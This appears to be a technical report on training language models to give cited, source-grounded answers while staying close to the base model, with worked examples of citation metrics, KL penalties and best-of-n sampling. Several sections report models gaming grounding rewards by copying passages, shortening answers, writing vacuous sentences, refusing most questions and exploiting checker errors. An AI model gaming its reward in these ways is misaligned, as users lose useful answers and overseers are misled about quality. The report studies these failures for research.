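# Tuning language models for grounded, cited answers while staying close to the base model

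## Grounding, citations and drift: the basic ideas

A large language model writes an answer piece by piece, using patterns stored in its parameters during training. It keeps no record of where a statement came from, and a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. A search component finds relevant documents, and the model receives them with the question and writes an answer with citations, so that readers can check its statements against the sources. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work roughly this way. Google says they reach more than 2 billion people, as noted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

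Asking a model to cite sources does not ensure good citations, so developers often train it further on the task. This training can unintentionally change the model's wording, content and unrelated abilities. Two early papers tried to make answers better supported by sources while preserving the model's other behaviour. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) leaves the model unchanged and edits its finished text against evidence. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced AGREE, which tunes a model on the best-supported of its own answers.

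### One question and its answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers with questions such as "When did the US break away from England?" For questions of this kind, the document collection is Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The passages are short so that people can check them more easily than whole web pages and so that more of them fit into the model's input. A retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the question. The model then receives an instruction, the question and the top few passages, and writes an answer that cites passages after each sentence.

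Suppose the model receives four passages. P1, on the Declaration of Independence, gives the date of the vote for independence and the date of the Declaration. P2, on the Treaty of Paris, gives the date of signing and Britain's recognition of the new country. P3, on the American Revolution, repeats the date of the vote. P4 describes Benjamin Franklin's years as a negotiator in Paris, without any dates. The model writes the following (an invented answer, for illustration):

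| | Sentence | Cites | Do the cited passages support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776. | P1, P3 | Yes |
| 2 | Two days later it adopted the Declaration of Independence. | P1 | Yes |
| 3 | Britain recognised American independence in the Treaty of Paris, signed on September 3, 1783. | P2 | Yes |
| 4 | Congress ratified the treaty on January 14, 1784. | P2 | No |

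Sentence 4 reads like the others, and its citation leads to a passage about the right treaty. But P2 contains nothing about ratification.

Deployed systems fail in much the same ways. Xu and colleagues split thousands of AI Overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each with the text of the cited pages, and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of all claims. For example, one overview said Coachella 2026 tickets were on sale at AXS, a seller that none of its sources mentioned. Another 2.7% of claims contradicted the cited pages. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The 7.0% figure may be somewhat high, since the researchers left out social media pages and could read only the visible part of paywalled pages.

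### Measuring support

98,020 claims are too many to check by hand, so researchers use an entailment model. The model takes a premise (here the cited passage) and a hypothesis (the sentence), and returns a probability that the premise supports the hypothesis. The probability should be close to 1 for P2 and sentence 3, and close to 0 for P2 and sentence 4. A cut-off turns it into a yes or a no.

Entailment models make mistakes. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) compared 12 automatic measures with human labels on 11 datasets. Its entailment model averaged 81.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 means that every supported text scores above every unsupported one. Results were worse when the source text was longer than about 200 words, and the best measures all missed some small distortions, such as a text that called "philately" a French word when its source said it was the English version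 of one. Gao, Yen and colleagues used an entailment model from this project as their checker, as did Ye and colleagues.

More recent work often uses a general-purpose language model with a strict prompt to check whether a source supports a statement. The prompt in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) supplies a source document and a single statement, forbids outside knowledge, and requires a "No" if the statement adds any detail that the document lacks, however plausible. It is unclear how much a stronger model helps. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and sources and found no statistically significant differences among them on factual support.

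Given a checker, a score for the whole answer is a matter of averaging. Ye and colleagues define the grounding score of an answer A with citations C as

G(A, C) = (1/n) × Σ φ(E_i, s_i)

where n is the number of sentences, s_i is a sentence, E_i is the text of all the passages it cites, joined together, and φ is the entailment model's verdict. In the example the verdicts are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so G = 3/4 = 0.75.

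Citation recall, as Gao, Yen and colleagues define it, is nearly the same thing. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support it, and 0 otherwise. Recall is the average over sentences, again 0.75. Citation precision is the average over citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence scores 1 for recall and the citation is not "irrelevant", and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage. Four of the five citations in the example score 1. The one on sentence 4 scores 0 because that sentence has no support, so precision is 4/5 = 0.8.

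Suppose sentence 3 cites P4 as well as P2. The extra citation scores 0 because P2 alone establishes both the recognition and the date, and P4 establishes neither, even though its account of Franklin's negotiations is relevant to the treaty in the everyday sense. Precision falls to 4/6, or about 0.67, while recall stays at 0.75. The double citation on sentence 1 does not lower precision, because each passage supports the sentence independently. The metric was designed to allow this because human writers also cite redundant sources for important claims. The rule is cruder with partial support, since a passage that supports half a sentence counts as irrelevant whenever another citation supports the whole sentence.

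It is easy to confuse a source that is on topic with one that supports the claim, and *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* scores topic and support separately. One of its deliberately misleading test claims describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook covers the subject but doesn't support the claim, because a Taylor series is generally an infinite sum. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites work arguing that yes-or-no verdicts are a poor proxy for citation quality, and recommends human review where the stakes are high.

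### Grounded, true and correct

A statement is grounded if the given documents support it, and true if it matches the world. An answer is correct if it gives the requested information, which in practice usually means that it matches a reference answer. Sentence 4 in the example is true, since Congress did ratify the treaty on that day, but it is not grounded, so a checker that follows its instructions should reject it. Honovich and colleagues chose this strict standard because agreement with a given source is better defined than agreement with reality, which people judge differently depending on what they know.

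An answer can also be grounded and false. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), which first ran in The New York Times, describes a journalist who published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's AI answer ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his win. A good source does not guarantee a good answer. Google's system linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own site, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction. In the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied, the credibility of the sources had almost no correlation with the support for the claims (about 0.045).

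Accuracy and grounding can move in opposite directions. The Miami Herald article reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews by Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi tested 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of accurate answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, answers that were both accurate and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches, and Oumi's checker was an AI system that could err. Neither point obviously explains such a large rise in unsupported answers between two runs of the same test.

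Correctness needs its own measure because an answer can be true, perfectly grounded and still of little use. Gao, Yen and colleagues tried two ways of cheating on their benchmark: returning the top retrieved passage with a citation to itself, and returning only its first two sentences. Both earned almost perfect citation scores, but the full passage scored poorly on fluency, and the two sentences scored poorly on correctness because they covered too little of what the question asked.

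### Tuning and drift

In this report, the base model is the model before the tuning under discussion, and the tuned model is the same model afterward. The term "base model" often refers more narrowly to a raw model fresh from pretraining, which has only learned to continue text, but the base models discussed here usually already follow instructions. For example, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) started from the "Instruct" versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Retaining by Doing*.

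Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make example answers to a fixed set of questions more probable. Training lowers the average of −log π(y | x) over the examples, where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y for question x. The example answers may come from people, another model, or the base model itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself rather than from fixed examples, so those answers change as the model changes. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

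Drift is the movement of the tuned model's outputs away from the base model's, in wording, content or general ability. Some drift is intended, since a model that never cites has to change to start citing. The rest is unwanted, so Ye and colleagues set out to improve grounding "without heavily deviating from the original generations". Whether a method achieves this depends on how researchers measure the deviation, and there are three common ways to do so.

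KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y))

summed over all possible answers y, and the unit is the nat. Say that the base model answers "1776" with probability 0.8 and "1783" with probability 0.2, and that tuning makes the two equally likely. Then KL(base‖tuned) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. Identical distributions give 0, and there is no upper limit: if tuning had pushed "1776" down to 0.01, the result would be about 3.19. The order matters. For the even split, KL(tuned‖base) is about 0.22. Both orders appear in the literature, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Real answers are too long and varied to list, and researchers estimate the sum from samples.

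Edit distance compares two texts instead of two models. The usual version counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Gao, Dai and colleagues used it to measure how much of an original passage their editing preserved. It takes little compute and needs no access to a model's probabilities, but it does not measure changes in meaning. Changing "1783" to "1784" is one substitution and can make a true sentence false, while a faithful paraphrase may replace most of the characters. Edit distance also suits editing better than tuning. A model that samples its answers can word the same answer differently on two tries, so the edit distance between them may be large even though the model has not changed and the KL divergence is zero.

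The most practical way to measure drift is to test the model before and after tuning on tasks unrelated to the tuning, and average the drop in scores. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used general-knowledge questions, programming problems and tests of following instructions, among others. Such tests only detect losses in the abilities they cover, so they could miss a change in the model's tone or in its answers to contested questions.

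Studies disagree on how well KL divergence predicts a tuned model's losses on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(base‖tuned), measured on the new task alone, predicted these losses well. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found a looser relation, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and datasets, and some cases where a higher divergence came with a smaller loss. When they tuned a small Llama model on its own correct answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions, the KL divergence was 39.3 and the model lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When they used a larger model's answers instead, the divergence was higher, at 48.4, but the loss was smaller, at 28.9 points. They estimated KL from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

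## Why training for grounding changes what a model says

Tuning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well in training. Better-supported answers can score well, but so can shorter or vaguer answers, answers copied from a document, and answers that exploit a mistake in the checker. If the training examples come from people or another model, the tuned model also picks up their style and facts. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place or make them worse.

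### Answers that ignore the question

The grounding score G(A, C) depends only on the answer and the cited passages, not on the question. In *RARR*, Gao and colleagues pointed out that an editor could therefore reach 100% attribution by replacing a text with any retrieved document, because every document supports itself. In the example about American independence, the model could raise its score from 0.75 to 1 by returning P4, the passage on Franklin's years in Paris, and citing P4. But the user asked for a date, and P4 contains none.

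In practice, models copy in part. *Copying Is Not Grounding* trained models with a reward R equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. It counts a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall inside verbatim matches of five words or more. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, s_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, and ρ the proportion of sentences that are copies. Then

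R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

In one collection of model answers, human annotators found that 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% raises the reward from about 0.90 to 0.96, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

The training runs showed the same pattern. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the share of its words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and a measure of how often they contained the reference answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

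### Answers that say less

The shrinkage follows from averaging. Here are some ways to raise the score of the four-sentence answer about independence, in which only sentence 4, on the treaty's ratification, lacks support:

| Change to the answer | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Split sentence 3 into two supported sentences | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Delete sentence 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
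| Replace sentence 4 with "The treaty was signed," citing P2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Delete everything except sentence 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Find a passage that gives the ratification date, and cite it | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4/4 = 1 |

Only the last change keeps all the information and supports it, but it earns no more than deleting three quarters of the answer.

Averaging also penalises sentences that are probably supported. Suppose an answer has n sentences with an average score of g, and the model could add one with a probability p of being supported. The expected score becomes (n × g + p)/(n + 1), which is higher than g only if p is higher than g. If three sentences are certain to be supported and a fourth has an 80% chance, adding the fourth lowers the expected score from 1 to 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model to drop any sentence that is less likely to be supported than the average,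 however useful it is. As those sentences disappear, the average rises, and sentences that used to be above it fall below it.

A model can also pass a support check by writing sentences that say very little. *Copying Is Not Grounding* calls a sentence vacuous if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. With a penalty for copying, the Qwen model copied only 11.8% of its words, but the vacuous share of its sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4%. It declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1%. The share of supported sentences still rose, to 92.0%. Even if every answered question scored 100%, the refusals must have averaged at least about 88%, so the checker evidently accepted most of them as supported.

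Refusals score poorly on a measure that counts supported claims. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores answers on both the share of their claims that evidence supports and the number of supported claims relative to the number expected for that kind of question. An answer with no supported claims, such as a refusal, scores 0. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to abstain when it was likely to be wrong cut its average score on five benchmarks from 65.6 to 30.2.

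### Rewarding detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) encountered both short answers and irrelevant ones, and designed a reward to prevent them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions from memory. They checked the answers with VeriScore, which splits each answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each claim. The objective resembles grounding, except that the search happens after the model has written its answer.

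When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and almost free of errors, but it told the user very little about Wildes.

Their reward for an answer in the right format is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

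where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the evidence supports. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred the tuned model's answer to the original model's.

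| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

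Rewarding precision and detail together produced answers with the highest precision and many more supported claims, but the judge rated them lowest because the model had padded them with true general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate above 50%. Giving more weight to detail made the model pad its answers again.

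The precision reward did not shorten the answers here, since the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. This may be because the formula has an extra 1 in the denominator, which its authors added only to avoid dividing by zero but which also favours longer answers. One correct claim earns 1/2, while fifty correct claims earn 50/51. Answers did lose detail under supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, supported claims fell to 17.5.

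Controlling for length did not keep the win rate from falling either. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Each pair contained a more precise and a less precise answer whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Precision reached 67.8%, about the same as with the best rewards, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

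### Example answers written by someone else

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers instead of a reward. Suppose a historian answers the question about independence and adds the ratification date from memory. Training then makes the model more likely to give that date, even if the passages lack it and the model had never learned it. With enough examples like this, a model may learn to supply such details whether or not it has any basis for them.

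*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with biographies. Its measure, FActScore, splits a text into small claims and reports the percentage that are correct. Llama-2 7B scored 39.1 when writing from memory and 55.4 when it received retrieved documents. Although the biographies written with documents contained a higher share of correct facts, a model tuned on them scored 35.7 when writing from memory, while one tuned on biographies written from memory scored 37.9.

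That gap is small for a test on 183 people, but preference training produced a much larger one. When Lin and colleagues used DPO to favour the more accurate of the model's own biographies, the score rose to 41.6. When they used it to favour biographies written with documents over the model's own, the score fell to 23.5, and the average number of errors per biography rose from 22.0 before any tuning to 34.9. Unfamiliar facts may not fully explain this, since the two sets of biographies could also differ in style.

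The style of the training answers mattered in their larger experiment, which tuned Llama-2 70B on human-written answers to 3,200 varied instructions. Compared with the untuned model, the tuned one put more correct facts into each biography (21.1 against 15.3) but also about twice as many errors (26.8 against 13.5). It had apparently learned to write answers as long as the human ones without having enough knowledge to fill them. Training on the model's own answers instead raised the biography score from 44.7 to 48.5, but it didn't improve the score on every test and made the model slightly worse at following instructions. The best compromise was to use the model's own answers for factual questions and human answers for everything else.

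Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, isolated the effect of tuning on unfamiliar facts. They first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. For each question, they used ten prompts with different examples, and took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these answers was right. They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions without giving it documents.

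The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell only as it learned them. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. But when training on only unknown facts continued for 50 passes through the data, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%. On the facts that the model had originally known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

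A linear formula described the pattern well, explaining 86% of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the fraction of the whole dataset made up of known facts the model has fitted, and U is the same for unknown facts. For a dataset split evenly between the two, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, dropping to 36.4% once it has fitted the unknown ones too. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented this decline. The model then answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long training lasted.

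The harm extended to types of question absent from the training data, and Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. Later work points to a different mechanism. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models and attributed it mainly to interference between similar facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports the related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

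These experiments tested models that answered from memory. A model tuned to cite documents has the passages in its input, both in training and in use, so it can use facts that it has not memorized. The danger should be limited mostly to details in the example answers that the passages do not contain. An entailment model can filter out many of those details, but it does not affect the writer's style.

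### Errors in the checker

Filtering has its own weakness, because it keeps the unsupported sentences that the entailment model wrongly accepts. Suppose the passages support 80 of 100 candidate sentences, and the entailment model accepts 90% of the supported sentences and 10% of the others. It accepts 72 supported sentences and 2 unsupported ones, so the real error rate drops from 20% to under 3%. But the error rate measured with the same entailment model is zero, because it cannot detect the two remaining errors. Training on the accepted sentences makes everything in them more likely, including errors of that kind. In reinforcement learning the effect can build up, because the language model keeps writing new answers and is rewarded for every error that the entailment model misses.

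Such errors follow patterns. The entailment models in *TRUE* missed small distortions of a source, so a tuned model could learn to write sentences that are almost right. *Core* (2024) found that checkers that split a text into claims often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) saw a model exploit the stylistic biases of a language model that rated factuality. They also found that a VeriScore reward lowered the quality of answers.

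Evaluating with a different checker from the one used in training is a partial safeguard. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the researchers trained with a fast version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original, which runs on different models. A model that had only learned the quirks of the training checker's models should do worse on the original. But both versions extract claims, search for evidence and compare the two, so they could share mistakes that come from the procedure. The researchers acknowledged that a model might adapt to such quirks, and they had no human ratings to test for it. They cited an estimate of $4 per answer for human fact-checking.

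### Change that grounding requires

Training for grounding should change a model's answer if the answer was wrong or its sources did not support it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tuning a model to avoid factual errors reduced the number of claims per answer on a biography test from 30.0 to 13.6. Nearly all of the reduction was in wrong claims, as the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

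Measures of drift do not distinguish correcting an error from introducing one. Suppose the base model gives a wrong date with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, and tuning swaps these probabilities. KL(base‖tuned) is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. It would be the same if the base model had given the right date with probability 0.9 and tuning had reduced that to 0.1.

Grounding requires a model to remove or repair unsupported statements and to add citations. It doesn't require the model to reword or drop sentences that the passages already supported, or to answer unrelated questions differently. In the independence example, sentence 4 has to go or find a source, and sentences 1 to 3 can stay as they are. Gao and colleagues used a similar idea to evaluate edited text. They asked people whether a revision kept the original intent, and they also measured edit distance, because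 a revision can keep the intent and still reorder words, change the style or add unnecessary information.

It can be hard to tell how much change is necessary. One worked example in the editing prompt starts from the claim that airflow switches between a person's nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The retrieved article says the switch happens about every two hours on average. The example's correction replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours" and leaves the rest of the text alone. The edit is small, but the quoted evidence does not mention sleep, so a strict checker could still reject the sentence.

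The system's purpose also matters. Most assistants don't need to replace a good paraphrase with a verbatim quotation, but a tool for finding quotations should. A strict grounding objective also requires the model to delete sentence 4 if no source is found, even though the user then loses a correct fact.

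## Stating the goal: grounded answers that the base model would itself give

Many answers to a question can pass a support check, and the base model would almost never give most of them. An objective for grounded tuning therefore has to specify which of the passing answers the tuned model should give. Ye and colleagues proposed choosing by the base model's probabilities. But their formula has a surprising solution, and the rule they used to train AGREE leads to a different result.

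### AGREE's objective

For a question Q and documents D, the aim is to find a tuned model M_A that maximises

E[ M_B(A | Q, D) × 1{G(A, C) ≥ τ} ]

E is the average over answers A and citations C that the tuned model produces. M_B(A | Q, D) is the probability that the base model gives answer A to the same question Q with the same documents D. G is the grounding score, and τ is a threshold. The factor 1{...} equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. A poorly grounded answer therefore contributes nothing to the average, and a well-grounded one contributes its probability under the base model.

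M_B applies to the answer's text without its citations, so adding citations does not count as a departure from the base model. The base model also has the documents in its input, so its probabilities reflect what it would write with them, which can differ from what it would write without them.

In what follows, y is an answer to one fixed question, π_0(y) is its probability under the base model, and q(y) is its probability under the tuned model. This frees the letters A to D to name four answers to the question about American independence. Suppose the base model gives only these four, with invented probabilities:

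| Answer | Content | Base probability | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four sentences, two of them unsupported | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | The earlier four-sentence answer, in which only the ratification date is unsupported | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| C | Answer B without the ratification sentence | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | Only the sentence about the vote of July 2, 1776 | 0.05 | 1 |

With τ = 0.75, answers B, C and D pass, and the base model passes half the time.

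### Why the optimum is a single answer

For these four answers, the quantity to maximise is

0 × q(A) + 0.30 × q(B) + 0.15 × q(C) + 0.05 × q(D)

This is a weighted average of 0, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so it is at most 0.30, and it reaches 0.30 only when q(B) = 1. The best possible tuned model therefore always gives answer B. A model that never gave A but kept B, C and D in their original proportions would score only 0.23. By the same argument, the optimum for any question puts all probability on the passing answer that is most probable under the base model.

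The resulting divergence from the base model, KL(tuned‖base), is ln(1/0.30), or 1.20 nats. All the divergences below use this order. The opposite order, KL(base‖tuned), is infinite for any tuned model that never gives answer A, because the base model gives A half the time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained that if training only maximises an average reward, the best model produces nothing but the highest-scoring text. They called this distribution collapse and pointed out that it happens even if the reward is perfect. AGREE's formula includes the base model's probabilities, but as a reward, so it has the same weakness.

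Korbak and colleagues noted that a full distribution makes it possible to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality. They conceded that in translation and summarisation there is a case for seeking only the single best answer, since a user sees only one.

The most probable passing answer is also likely to be short, a fault that grounded tuning already tends to produce. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a model writes. If each token's probability is typically about 0.8, a 20-token answer has a probability of about 0.01 and a 100-token answer about 2 in 10 billion. If the most probable passing answer does have 100 tokens, a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of about 22 nats from the base model.

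### Adding a penalty for departure

The usual way to keep a tuned model near its base is to subtract the departure from the reward. For a reward r(y) and a positive weight β, training maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β × KL(q‖π_0)

The penalty differs from AGREE's use of the base probabilities by one term. Written out,

−KL(q‖π_0) = Σ q(y) × ln π_0(y) − Σ q(y) × ln q(y)

The first sum, like AGREE's formula, is highest when the tuned model always gives the base model's most probable answer. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of q, which grows as the model spreads its probability over more answers. Their total is highest when q equals π_0.

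The solution is

π*(y) = π_0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, measure how far any q lies from π*:

KL(q‖π*) = Σ q(y) × ln[ q(y) × Z / (π_0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ] = KL(q‖π_0) − E_q[r(y)]/β + ln Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β × ln Z − β × KL(q‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q = π*, so q = π* maximizes J. Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian updating, in which the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof for agents and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference, a method for approximating Bayesian posteriors.

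Now let the reward be 1 for answers that reach the threshold and 0 for the others. The formula multiplies the weight of B, C and D by the same factor, exp(1/β), and leaves A's weight alone. The passing answers therefore keep their proportions of 6 to 3 to 1, and β only determines how often the model still gives A:

| β | A | B | C | D | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
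| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the same β can have very different effects on different base models. For the optimum to pass 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. The paper suggests choosing the target pass rate and calculating β from it.

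Values of β used in practice can be much smaller. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.05 when they tested the penalty in *Retaining by Doing*. In the four-answer example, the optimum at that setting would give answer A about once in 500 million tries. A penalty this weak hardly protects failing answers, but in theory it still keeps the passing answers in the same proportions as in the base model.

### The closest model that always passes

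As β approaches 0, the solution becomes the base model restricted to passing answers. Each passing answer y has probability π_0(y)/P, where P is the base model's pass rate, and each failing answer has probability 0. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explicitly trained toward this distribution for mathematical proofs, using a proof checker to decide which proofs pass.

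Of all the models that always pass, it is the one closest to the base. Call the restricted distribution π_pass. For passing answers π_0(y) = P × π_pass(y), so for any q that gives only passing answers,

KL(q‖π_0) = Σ q(y) × ln[ q(y) / (P × π_pass(y)) ] = KL(q‖π_pass) − ln P

The second term is the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q = π_pass. The minimum KL divergence from the base model for a q that always passes is therefore −ln P, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in the example. Of the 1.20 nats at AGREE's optimum, 0.69 come from never giving A, which the constraint requires, and 0.51 come from never giving C or D, which it doesn't.

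A higher threshold raises the minimum departure from the base model. With τ = 1, only C and D pass, and the closest model gives them in the ratio 3 to 1, a departure of −ln 0.20, or 1.61 nats. If the base model passed only once in a hundred tries, the minimum would be 4.6 nats. No method can avoid a large departure on a question that the base model rarely answers well.

Drawing answers from the base model until one passes samples from this distribution without any training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) analysed this procedure in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and derived the same cost. The procedure takes 1/P draws on average, which is two in the example but a hundred when P is 0.01. A model can then be trained to approximate the restricted distribution, and Kruszewski and colleagues showed that supervised fine-tuning on the base model's passing answers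 is one way to do this.

An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that this target is worth pursuing. They trained a small network to label images of digits as even or odd, and accepted any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. They then computed the fully accurate labelling closest to the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning on this labelling preserved more of the network's earlier ability than reinforcement learning did. They could compute it because the task has only ten labels, whereas nobody can list all the passing answers for a language model and their probabilities.

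Training toward the target with a weak penalty can also fail. Dymetman argued that a real model often cannot represent the restricted distribution exactly but can easily learn to repeat a single passing answer. When β is small, even a slight advantage in pass rate outweighs a large difference in KL, so training may collapse onto a few answers. He demonstrated this with three-symbol sequences that passed if the first and last symbols matched, using a model that chose the last symbol by looking only at the middle one. At β = 0.2, three of the nine passing sequences made up 97% of the model's output. At β = 0.1, a single sequence made up 97%. The restriction on this model is artificial, but a version that could represent the target also collapsed, because of the path that training took.

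### Taking the best of a few samples

For AGREE, Ye and colleagues sampled four answers to each question from the base model and trained on the one with the highest grounding score. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 4, and it uses neither the threshold nor a penalty.

In the example, the best of four is A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.50⁴, or 0.06. It is A or B if no sample is C or D, which has probability 0.80⁴, or 0.41, so B's share is 0.35. C and D share the remaining 0.59 in the ratio 3 to 1, provided that ties go to the first of the tied samples. This comes to 0.56 nats from the base model. The table compares it with the other targets:

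| Target | A | B | C | D | Average grounding score | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0 |
| AGREE's stated objective | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Base restricted to passing answers | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Always a best-grounded answer | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Best of four samples | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

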